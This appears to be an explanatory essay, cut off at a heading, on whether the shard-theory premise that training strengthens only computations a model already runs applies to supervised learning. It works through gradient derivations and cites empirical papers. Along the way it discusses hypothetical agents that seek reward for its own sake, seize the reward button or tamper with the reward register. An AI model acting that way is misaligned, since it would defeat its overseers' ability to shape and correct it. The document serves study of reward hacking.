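# Whether supervised gradients escape the premise that training reinforces only what already happened

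## The argument that training cannot instil a motive the model never acted on

Training adjusts a neural network, whose behaviour is near-random at first, over and over until its outputs score well by some measure. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have long worried that a network trained for high scores will come to want them and will pursue them in ways nobody intended. Since 2022, proponents of shard theory, an account of how values form in learning systems, have replied that this mostly will not happen. They argue that training strengthens behaviour and thinking that a network already shows, so it cannot strengthen a desire for high scores in a network that has never acted on one. They made this argument about reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from its own attempts. Language models get most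 of their training by learning to predict text that people wrote, and it is much less clear that the argument applies there.

### Parameters, gradients and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It uses them to turn an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are its internal computations. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Researchers call a model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the outputs are usually actions.

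Training usually works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad and small when it is good. The online guide *Loss Functions* explains that a language model's loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The gradient of the loss shows, for every parameter, which way a small change would move the loss and how steeply. Gradient descent changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with fresh examples. Each step is local, because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current network and contains no information about a very different network that would score better.

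The training signal comes mainly from labelled examples or from rewards. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture slides *Reward Hacking* give the standard definitions. In supervised learning, an algorithm learns a function from inputs to targets using a dataset of labelled pairs; in reinforcement learning, it learns to maximise its expected reward in an environment. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, is supervised because the target is the next token in the text. Fine-tuning on written sample answers is supervised too. Reinforcement learning typically comes afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the algorithms that made it popular for language models, REINFORCE and PPO among them, as policy-gradient methods that update a model on samples it has recently generated. A policy gradient makes those sampled outputs more or less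 likely according to the reward they received.

In either case, credit assignment determines which parameters change, and by how much, after a reward or an error. Turner's argument starts from this step.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues against the assumption that a sufficiently clever system trained by reinforcement will make reward its goal. He defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Offered a choice between pizza and a pleasure signal, for example, it would choose the signal.

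Pizza is also Turner's first example. Someone goes out with friends after work and bites into a slice. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that it would be fun to see friends, that the shop was close by, or that the slice was near enough to bite, and none of them is about reward. Turner then changes the story so that the person was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be and how it would activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment now strengthens these thoughts about reward, because they helped cause the bite, and the person moves somewhat towards acting for reward as such. The shift is only partial because the person also had ordinary thoughts about food and shops, which are strengthened too.

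In the second example, a human trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Turner asks the reader to replace the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater" for what the button delivers. While the agent tidies up, its network is probably computing things about trash and cans, and the button strengthens rules such as grabbing whatever the trash-detector places in the middle of the visual field. Suppose the agent later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. It could seize the button and press it for ever, but Turner asks why it would. No past update strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates, and knowing that pressing the button would cause one does not create that tendency. The agent has acquired a belief about reward but no motive to go with it, where a motive is an internal computation that steers a model's outputs toward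 some outcome across many situations.

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs:

1. Reward changes the parameters so as to strengthen the computations that led to it.
2. While a network earns its early rewards, its computations are about the task and not about reward.
3. Training can strengthen only what has already occurred in the model.
4. Therefore training strengthens computations about the task and does not produce a motive aimed at reward.
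5. Therefore a network that earned high reward all through training need not want reward.

Line 3 is the premise. Without it, line 1 would allow reward to build something new while strengthening what was already there, and line 4 would not follow. Line 5, however, says only that an inference is bad, and Turner argues for it without using the premise. To the objection that training selects for agents with high reward, he answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. He also gives a more mechanical reply. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. An agent motivated by reward therefore has no special advantage.

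Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion under the essay. He argued that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that just tries to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the first over time. He added that reward and task completion never coincide perfectly in practice, which breaks the tie in the red-object example. Steve Byrnes, who broadly agreed with Turner, said he would have softened the claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily", which is roughly the difference between line 4 and line 5. A reader who rejects the premise can still accept Byrnes's version, but the stronger conclusion, that reward is unlikely to become a trained agent's main goal, depends heavily on the premise.

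Line 2 has its own critics, and Turner anticipates them. Why wouldn't an agent early in training happen to think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", and have that thought strengthened? Suppose, he replies, that the room is blue. One could as well ask why the agent would not think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue", and end up devoted to blue walls. His point is that nothing singles out the reward thought in a network that has only just begun to learn. (In 2025 he conceded that pretraining on human text changes this, since a language model can arrive at reinforcement learning with such thoughts available.)

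Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they state conditions under which a reinforcement learner must end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of value estimates for every state of the world and passes the value of a distant reward back, step by step, to the states from which the learner can reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such a learner would eventually set out to get it. Turner accepts the theorems but denies that their conditions ever hold in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave most actions untried. He concludes that no theorem guarantees that they will discover how rewarding it is to press the reward button.

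*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic appraisal written in a training programme for alignment researchers, describes how an agent might explore that far. An agent with a strong exploration bonus learns that it is in training and that a register holds its reward, grows curious about setting the register to a high value, and is capable enough to do it. The story requires eight conditions to hold, and the author rates it as at least plausible. It challenges the view that reward-directed agents are impossible, but it is consistent with the premise, because the agent tampers with the register first and reward strengthens the tampering afterwards.

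Turner does not think agents that value reward are impossible. Turner denies that agents will "intrinsically and primarily" value reward, but allows that capable ones will probably have weaker, secondary values around it. Turner cites people as the best remaining evidence for the other side, because many humans seem to care a little about their own reward signals and some care a great deal.

### Shard theory and the parallel claim about loss

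The essay is part of a larger account, shard theory, that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. On this theory, values are many context-triggered computations, called shards, each built up by past reinforcement. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the case of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and over many such occasions the person comes to value the friendship. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), starts with a baby who flails at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar activates his inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens whatever computations were running just before. They run again the next time he sees a bright red disk like the lollipop. On this account, an adult is a collection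 of such computations, some of which can look ahead. Udell uses this to explain why most people avoid heroin even though they know how strongly it would reward them. They can foresee that their existing values would fare badly afterwards.

In his overview, Udell treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs have no effect on what it will observe next. He infers that a theory of the general case may well have implications for the special one. This classification is defensible, but it sorts kinds of training by whether the model influences its future inputs. The premise concerns whether the thing that training strengthens came from the model, and two kinds of training could differ on that even if they were alike in how the model's outputs affect its inputs.

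Turner himself extended the claim to loss in December 2022, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. The essay argues against the plan of writing down a perfect objective and then getting an AI to adopt it, and states that "loss is not the optimization target". On Turner's account, a loss function is a tool that shapes circuits in a network, as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel need not look like the statue. The gradient from each batch of training data changes how the network will behave in new situations, but this does not give the network the aim of making the loss small.

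Turner observes that "caring about low loss" could mean wanting a low value in the part of the computer that stores the loss, or it could mean wanting to make perfect predictions. Only a model with the first motive would welcome a bug that set its loss to zero. In this dispute, the desire for low loss means a motive to make the model's own training loss small. A language model could predict text very well, using computations about grammar, chemistry or the plots of novels, without having that motive, much like the agent that tidies trash and is indifferent to the button.

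The December essay supports the parallel with two cases, both of which concern learning from reward. Its worked example is trash again, under a policy gradient. Its main evidence is human: a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not acting to set off his own reward circuitry. Turner thinks past reinforcement produced the soldier's patriotism and loyalty to his friends, but that these motives do not have reward as their object. In discussing loss functions, the essay explicitly uses "reward" and "loss" somewhat interchangeably. This is harmless for the modest point that a training signal is different from a trained system's goal. It may matter for the premise, which is about how a particular signal acts on a network, because a reward and a supervised loss do not obviously act alike.

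### How Turner narrowed the essay

*Reward is not the optimization target* is more cautious now than when people argued about it in the summer of 2022. The first version applied the premise to reward, stating flatly that an agent that never thinks about reward before receiving it will not end up pursuing reward, since credit assignment would find no thoughts of reward to strengthen. Turner removed this statement on 15 November 2022. A note dated that day explains that the original had described reward as reinforcing the computations that ran before it arrived, and adds that "this is not true in general". The revised text describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so carving "cognitive grooves" into the agent.

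A weaker sentence replaces the deleted one. Turner now says training could combine two existing pieces, a prediction that pizza will be rewarding and a routine for reaching into a pocket, into a new motive, but that this is only one of many directions in which an agent's values could develop. He still thinks the most direct way for an agent to come to want reward is to have already acted on thoughts of reward. Elsewhere, the current text describes reward as both reinforcing what came before it and creating wholly new lines of thought, such as learning not to buy pizza on a full stomach. Line 3 of the numbered argument therefore loses its "only" and becomes the claim that training builds most readily on what is already there. A footnote gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves and, after one fright from a bear, can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

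An objection from supervised learning prompted this change. Christiano had asked why, on Turner's view, the language model GPT-3 would ever have started computing with the meanings of words, since it did nothing of the kind at the start of training and so there was nothing to strengthen. Turner had said in an earlier reply that the supervised case is different. He now answered that his focus on antecedent computations had been "imprecise/wrong for reasons like this".

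A second note, of 18 September 2023, limits the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. This leaves out model-based methods, such as MuZero, and value-based methods, such as DQN. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first separates model-based from model-free algorithms, then divides the model-free ones into policy-gradient and value-based methods. One reason for the restriction is that MuZero and its relatives search for actions that they predict will lead to high value, as *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out. An agent built that way uses something close to reward to choose each action, whatever its history of reinforcement.

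Supervised learning is not on that tree, so strictly speaking the 2022 essay now makes no claim about it. Turner has not always kept to this restriction. In a later comment, he called the essay his most important post of 2022 and hoped its lesson would inform thinking about "everything from supervised fine-tuning to reward overoptimization". The December essay on loss never had such a restriction.

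### Outputs and computations

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because the premise that training reinforces only what already happened can mean two things. One is that training can make an output, such as a token or an action, more likely only if the model has sampled it. The other is that training can strengthen internal processing only if it is already present to some degree.

In the essay's comment section, Wei Dai and Pope argued from different readings of the premise. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input and eventually asks itself whether increasing it would be good. He suggested that even if the agent answers "bad", training should push it toward "good", because a slight change that made it give that answer would raise its expected reward. Pope replied that the algorithm "is not that clever", and that no gradient points toward answering "good" if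 the agent never tries it. This is the premise about outputs, and it comes close to describing how a policy gradient works. Oliver Sourbut supported Pope but added one exception, which is that an untried action can still become more likely as a side effect when an update meant for something else changes shared parameters.

Matthew Gray raised a different objection. He argued that if some parameter in the network already governs how strongly it acts for the sake of reward, the gradient can turn that parameter up directly, almost regardless of how the agent has answered a philosophical question. Turner replied in part with Pope's point that a policy gradient raises the probability of actions that have earned reward and will not by itself find a better, untried one. He also said that a freshly initialised network is unlikely to contain such a parameter, and that if simpler habits already earn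 the reward, such as grabbing a lollipop on sight, they leave little gradient for anything else. This part of the disagreement is about what the network contains, so it concerns the premise about computations.

Turner's conclusion about motives depends on that second reading. The two people in the pizza story take the same bite, one while thinking about friends and the other while thinking about reward. Since their outputs are identical, a rule about which outputs training can strengthen cannot explain why they turn out differently. The premise about outputs explains only why an agent that has never touched the reward button does not drift towards touching it. Either premise can also fail while the other holds. For example, a gradient might raise the probability of an output the model has never sampled, while amplifying only processing that was already happening inside the model.

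The argument so far assumes that the model learns from its own behaviour. In supervised training, the target is the next word in a text that someone else wrote, and the update raises that word's probability even if the model would almost never have produced it. This leaves open whether an argument based on what the model has already done applies to supervised training.

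## What the supervised gradient and the policy gradient each compute

The two kinds of update are easiest to compare at the last step of a language model's arithmetic. There the model has a raw score, or logit, for each token it might produce next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

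Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. Because all the probabilities share one denominator, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token. The derivations below show how each kind of training would change the logits if they could move freely. In a real network, the chain rule then converts the gradient on the logits into a gradient on the parameters, in the same way for both.

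### The push on one token

Supervised training starts from a target token t in the dataset. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_t, and by the softmax formula log p_t equals z_t minus the logarithm of the denominator. Its slope is 1 − p_t for the target's own logit and −p_i for any other. If p is the list of probabilities and y is a list with a 1 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else, the whole push is

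y − p

The target token's logit goes up by one minus its probability, and every other token's logit goes down by that token's probability.

Under a policy gradient, the model first samples a token a from its own probabilities, and a grader returns a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, and the remainder is the advantage A. It then raises log p_a in proportion to A, so the same slopes give

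A(e_a − p)

where e_a has a 1 in the place of the sampled token. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) writes this out token by token: the sampled token's logit changes by A(1 − p_a), every other logit changes by −A times that token's probability, and the changes add up to zero. A positive advantage therefore moves probability towards the sampled token, and a negative one moves it away.

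If the model happens to sample the target and the advantage is 1, the two pushes are identical. Usually it will sample something else, so the fair comparison is with the average over samples. Token a comes up with probability p_a, and the average push on token i works out as

p_i(r_i − J)

where r_i is the reward for token i and J is the expected reward. The baseline cancels, so it affects how much the push varies from sample to sample but not its average. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, derive this expression for bandits, the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few options with fixed rewards. In problems with many situations, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows, the expression has the same form, multiplied by how often the policy gets into the situation in question.

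The supervised push on the target has size 1 − p_t, which is largest when the model assigns the target the lowest probability. The average push under a policy gradient instead includes the factor p_i, so a rare output receives a small average push however good it is, because the model rarely produces it.

### Four tokens

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and the fourth is the target. The supervised push is

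(−0.7, −0.2, −0.099, 0.999)

Now let the same model learn by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for the fourth token and 0 for the others. The expected reward J is 0.001. The average push on the fourth token is 0.001 × (1 − 0.001), the push on the first is 0.7 × (0 − 0.001), and the full list is

0.001 × (−0.7, −0.2, −0.099, 0.999)

The average policy gradient is the supervised gradient made a thousand times smaller. With no baseline, sampling the fourth token produces exactly the supervised gradient, sampling any other token produces a gradient of zero, and the fourth token is sampled on average once in a thousand tries. If the logits were free parameters, one step of size 1 would raise the fourth token's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0045 with the supervised gradient, and to about 0.0010015 with the average policy gradient.

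In practice, an algorithm has only samples. The probability that the target never appears in 100 samples is 0.999^100, or about 0.90, so about nine in ten batches of that size would contain only zero rewards. GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, makes no update from such a batch because no answer is better than average.

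Both gradients are nonzero on all four logits, so both reach every parameter that influences those logits. For this reward, they also point in the same direction. They differ in size and in where the output comes from. The supervised gradient uses a target from the dataset, whereas the policy gradient can use that output only after the model produces it.

The two gradients agree in direction only within a single context. A training step sums the gradients from many contexts, and with rewards like this one the policy gradient weights each context by the probability the model already gives to the right output, so the total favours contexts the model already handles fairly well. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) observes the same for whole answers, where sequences that are already likely dominate the updates. A reward with partial credit would break the agreement even in a single context. If the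 second token received a reward of 0.5, its logit would rise almost ninety times as fast as the target's, though the target receives twice the reward.

The premise about outputs is also slightly inexact. Suppose the model samples the first token and gets an advantage of −1. The push is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.099, 0.001), and all three unsampled tokens, including the target, become more likely. If the model had sampled the second token with the same advantage, the target would have become less likely, because the first token would have gained most of the freed probability. These side effects cancel on average when every token gets the same reward. A policy gradient can therefore make an unsampled output more likely as a side effect, but it cannot single out a particular one.

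### Supervised training written as reinforcement

It is possible to write the supervised gradient as if the model had been learning from its own samples. The identity, in which ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters, is

∇ log p(y) = average over samples a from the model of [ (1 if a = y, otherwise 0) × 1/p(a) × ∇ log p(a) ]

Only samples that match the target y contribute. The model produces them with probability p(y), and the weight 1/p(y) cancels that probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this to describe supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer and an extra weight of 1/p. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for each token in pretraining and treats the weight as part of the reward, so the reward is 1/p for the target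 token and 0 for every other token. The other tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

The identity equates two averages, but this does not mean that whatever holds for reinforcement learning also holds for supervised training, or that a model learning from its own samples can learn from outputs it never produces. Supervised training does not actually draw the samples in the identity. In the four-token example, the reward for the target would be 1,000, and a model that did learn from samples with that reward would get the right gradient on average but no reward in nine batches out of ten.

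Some researchers regard the weight as a defect. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *GFT* of "gradient explosion" when a model gives a reference token a very low probability, because 1/p is then very large. The phrase is misleading for a single token's logits. The weight multiplies an event of probability p, and the resulting gradient on any one logit is never larger than 1. The weight 1/p measures how many times larger the supervised gradient is than the average policy gradient for an exact-match reward.

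The remedy in *On the Generalization of SFT* is to multiply each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treated as a constant. In the four-token example, this makes the supervised push a thousand times smaller and exactly equal to the average policy gradient, though its target still comes from the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average score on five benchmarks by 2.09 points, while the modified loss raised it by 15.66. On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 15.88 to 12.63 percent, while the modified loss raised it to 27.08. Strong pushes towards unlikely tokens are evidently a large part of what ordinary fine-tuning does, and they can harm a model that already knows the subject.

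*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) expresses a wide range of training methods in one formula. In its table, supervised fine-tuning and REINFORCE both multiply the gradient of an output's probability by an advantage and divide by the model's current probability for that output. The advantage is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning and either 1 or −1 for REINFORCE. The source of the outputs is a separate choice, made before any of these calculations.

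### From tokens to whole answers

The factor can be far larger than a thousand for a whole answer. Suppose the model gives each token in a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, given the tokens before it. No single token is surprising, but the model will produce the complete answer only about once in a million tries (2 to the power 20 is 1,048,576). It would need roughly 727,000 attempts for an even chance of producing it at least once.

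Supervised training avoids this difficulty because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss for the answer is the sum of 20 losses, one for each token. In a method called teacher forcing, the algorithm computes each loss given the correct preceding tokens, whether or not the model would have written them. The push on the target token is 0.5 at every position. If a grader gives a reward of 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else, the average policy gradient is the sum of the same 20 pushes divided by about a million.

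*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses this contrast in its model of multi-step reasoning. Its reinforcement learner generates every step itself and gets a reward only for the final state, while its supervised learner starts each step from the true current state and gets immediate correction on the next state. According to results that *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) reviews, supervised learning can also use data efficiently, reaching high accuracy by treating n worked solutions of T tokens each as nT separate next-token examples.

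A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every finite answer is possible in principle. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that many correct answers are still so improbable that no realistic number of samples will contain them. In practice, the premise about outputs concerns the answers that appear within a sampling budget, which for long answers are a tiny fraction of those the model could write.

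Trainers can also give the model part of the answer. If the first 15 of the 20 tokens are already in the prompt, the model will complete the rest about once in 32 tries, which gives training some correct answers to reinforce. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tests this approach with Qwen3-1.7B on 128 problems that were out of reach for ordinary sampling. The model first sees a share of a teacher's solution, and the share shrinks to nothing as training proceeds. Two versions of the method improved average scores by 9.0 and 10.5 points. Supervised training on the teacher's full solutions to the same problems improved them by only 3.0 points, although its loss had converged. The supervised gradient easily made the teacher's text likely, but this helped less on other problems than having the model find its own way to the answer.

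### Rewards that barely vary

The expression p_i(r_i − J) is also close to zero for every token when all the outputs a model is likely to produce earn about the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this for neural networks. For any given input, the size of the expected policy gradient is at most

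6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The standard deviation is taken over the model's own outputs. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model whose answers are uniformly poor gets as weak a signal as one whose answers are uniformly excellent. The supervised gradient has no such limitation and normally stays large until the loss is nearly as low as it can go.

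Poor sampling could also explain slow learning, so Razin and colleagues removed sampling from their experiments. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact expected gradient from the reward for every label. First they trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they assigned each example a single correct label, which for some examples was not among the labels the network had learned. On those examples, reinforcement with exact gradients failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. The pattern was the same for a simple network on handwritten digits, an image network on small photographs and a small language model on sentence similarity.

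For a simplified linear model, they also prove bounds on training time. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σ², while supervised training takes at most on the order of log(1/σ). Ignoring constants, these are about 1,000 and 3.5 for the reward in the four-token example.

The problem was common in a standard benchmark of text-generation tasks. Three of its seven datasets contained many inputs on which the pretrained model's answers all earned similarly low rewards. In NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, the model often just continued the passage. Reinforcement alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not improve on this. When Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reference answers, the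 same reinforcement procedure reached 0.537.

Reinforcement still reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after a full supervised phase, with reference answers for only 1 percent of the inputs and 40 percent of the usual number of supervised steps. Those steps had made some good answers likely enough to sample, so reinforcement could strengthen them. The premise about outputs may hold at every policy-gradient step, but an earlier supervised phase can determine which outputs are available to reinforce.

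### How a policy gradient can lose its best answer

Reinforcement can make an answer rarer even when the model already produces it regularly and it earns the highest reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this for REINFORCE with exact gradients in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In the problem they construct, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. Expected reward rises at every step of training, but the probability of a best answer first falls to an exponentially small value and takes exponentially many steps to recover.

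The averages derived above show how this can happen. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.09. The expected reward is 0.829. A step of size 1 raises the best answer's logit by 0.01 × 0.171, or about 0.002, and the second-best answer's logit by 0.9 × 0.071, or about 0.064. Because the second-best answer's logit rises so much more, the best answer's probability falls by about 5 percent. Expected reward still improves because the worst answer also loses probability.

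Mei and Osband simulate the same three rewards from a different starting point, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The exact policy gradient first moves toward the second-best answer and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. They attribute this delay to the worst answers, which lower the average reward and so make the second-best answer look better than average. Their algorithm gives more weight to outputs that are both good and surprising, and it moves away from the second-best answer much faster.

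A common safeguard is to penalise the model for departing from its starting point. Huang and colleagues show that this does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is also too weak to protect the best answer. Regularly moving the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the model does prevent the collapse, under conditions they specify. Supervised training on a single fixed target does not go through this collapse, because with free logits and small steps, the push y − p always raises the target's probability.

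So a computation's outputs can occur and earn a high reward without becoming more common, because they compete with other outputs that earn nearly as much and occur more often. This fits Turner's point that simpler habits can leave little gradient for anything else.

Evidence from larger language models is mixed. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement with automatic checking tends to make correct solutions even less likely when they had low probability under the original model. But *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts were all wrong, and finds that the model solved about 65 percent of them during training. A problem counted as solved if any later set of eight attempts included a correct answer. Failing eight times does not show that the model could not produce a correct answer, since a model that succeeds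 on 1 percent of attempts will fail eight times in a row 92 percent of the time. Some of the solutions may therefore have turned up in later samples, and others may have become likely because training on other problems changed shared parameters.

### Cross-entropy on a model's own answers

All the supervised training so far used text from outside the model. A widely used alternative, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, has the model write many answers, discards those that fail a check, and fine-tunes on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy loss. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that this method can use only what the starting model produced. It uses the supervised formula but, like a policy gradient, needs the model to supply the output. In the four-token example, with a budget of 100 samples, the combinations give the following results.

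| Training method | Source of the target | Push on the target's logit | Effect if the model never samples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on a dataset | Dataset | 0.999 | Full push |
| Cross-entropy on a dataset, multiplied by p | Dataset | 0.000999 | Small push |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | Model | 0.000999 on average | None |
| Cross-entropy on the model's own correct samples | Model | 0.999 if the target appears | None |

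The loss formula determines how strongly an update pushes the model toward a target, but the source of the data determines whether it can push toward a target the model never samples. The last method, cross-entropy on the model's own filtered samples, gives the target its full push in the one batch in ten that contains it and does nothing in the other nine. Like a policy gradient, it therefore reinforces only outputs the model has already produced.

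*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses of cross-entropy with a single objective, which weights each rewarded answer by its reward. When someone else has fixed the answers in advance and each has a reward of 1, the objective is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the model generates the answers, the objective is that of methods such as STaR and ReST, which alternate between sampling and fine-tuning. Likewise, if a trainer feeds an expert's answer into REINFORCE with a reward of 1 and does not correct for the model not having written it, the update is the supervised one and the premise about outputs no longer applies.

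In some settings, supervised and policy-gradient training on self-generated data are nearly the same. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO and removes the penalty for diverging from the original model and the step that rescales rewards within a group. It gives a reward of 1 to correct answers below a length limit and 0 to the rest, which reduces the objective to cross-entropy on the model's own short, correct answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way cut its average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy went from 59.0 to 59.9 percent. The share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts went from 73.5 to 73.6 percent. The training made the model's answers much shorter by selecting among answers it could already give.

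The loss formula still affects how much a model learns from its own samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same counting problems, 4-billion-parameter model and checker. Chaudhry tuned the fine-tuning method over 27 runs and left GRPO at a standard recipe, but GRPO finished 8 to 11 points ahead on all three sets of training problems. On problems of mixed difficulty, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3 to 69.6 percent, and GRPO raised it to 78.8. Fine-tuning in three rounds, with fresh samples from the improving model, closed about 30 percent of the gap on one set of problems. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its much more frequent sampling or other differences that the experiment did not separate.

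The fine-tuning data illustrate the premise about outputs. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and for five problems none was correct, so cross-entropy had no targets for them. A dataset of written solutions would have supplied those targets. Neither method enlarged the set of test problems that the model could solve within 64 attempts, but this is weak evidence of a limit because the original model already solved 98 percent of the test problems.

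Whether training is supervised therefore does not reliably show whether the premise about outputs applies. The premise does not apply to pretraining on human text or to fine-tuning on answers written by people or by a different model, but it does apply to fine-tuning on a model's own best answers, even though the loss function is the same.

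## The case that supervised gradients escape the premise

Training on text from outside the model escapes the premise about outputs, but it is less obvious that it also escapes the premise about computations. The best-known argument that it does comes from Paul Christiano, who took Turner to be saying that if an agent isn't thinking about reward, gradient descent will never find policies that depend on thinking about reward. Christiano asked why, in that case, Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3 ever thinks about the meanings of words "rather than simply thinking about statistical associations between words".

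Christiano deliberately chose a supervised example. He thought that reward and task completion always differ a little in practice, so an agent does not need to explore to get a training signal that favours caring about reward. The remaining question is how well gradient descent handles supervised problems, and GPT-3 is the obvious example.

Turner replied by pointing to a footnote in which he had already granted that credit assignment does more than reshuffle existing thoughts, because gradient descent can train image classifiers starting from random parameters. He also conceded that someone who had read only the essay might wonder why he believed gradient descent could train anything at all. To explain why it can, he gave the example of an agent in a maze that is reinforced for moving right when the exit is on the right. The update favours processing that outputs "right" when there is an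 exit on that side but not when there is a wall, so the network has to develop a way to tell exits from walls. Turner saw no similar reason for it to develop features about the register that stores its reward.

He wrote of GPT-3, "Supervised learning provides exact gradients towards the desired output, unlike RL." But he did not think this difference resolved the problem, because, he added, Christiano could equally have asked why reinforcement learning ever teaches a policy anything. He later gave this exchange as his reason for revising the essay.

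Turner already concedes a good deal in the maze reply. The agent had no exit-detector at the start, and Turner expects it to develop one because it would help produce the rewarded action. That argument relies on the detector being useful, whether or not the computation existed beforehand.

### What a gradient measures

A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, even if the network has never run with any of the changed values.

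Consider a very small case. A network has 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and all its weights are zero, so it gives two possible labels a probability of one half each whatever the input. The correct label y is 1 when the 37th input is +1, and 0 otherwise. Under cross-entropy loss, the push on the weight from input j is the average of

(y − ½) × x_j

This is ½ on every example for the 37th input, because the two factors always have the same sign, and it averages to zero for every other input. The network's output depended on none of the 100 inputs before the first step, and afterward it depends on the right one.

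Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, describe how training works in general. It in effect compares how well the target correlates with the function the network computes and with the functions computed by "slightly perturbed versions" of the network, then adjusts the network towards higher correlation. So the network need not compute anything useful, as long as some close neighbour does slightly better.

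This example supports Turner's remark that the puzzle is just as much about reinforcement learning. If the network samples a label and earns a reward of 1 for the correct one, it is right half the time, and the average policy gradient is exactly half the supervised gradient. Training with it would therefore also find the 37th input. The two gradients differ greatly when the model rarely produces the right output, because the average policy gradient then becomes tiny. Gradients in general can therefore build what is absent, but supervised training can do so even for outputs the model would hardly ever produce.

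### Finding hidden bits

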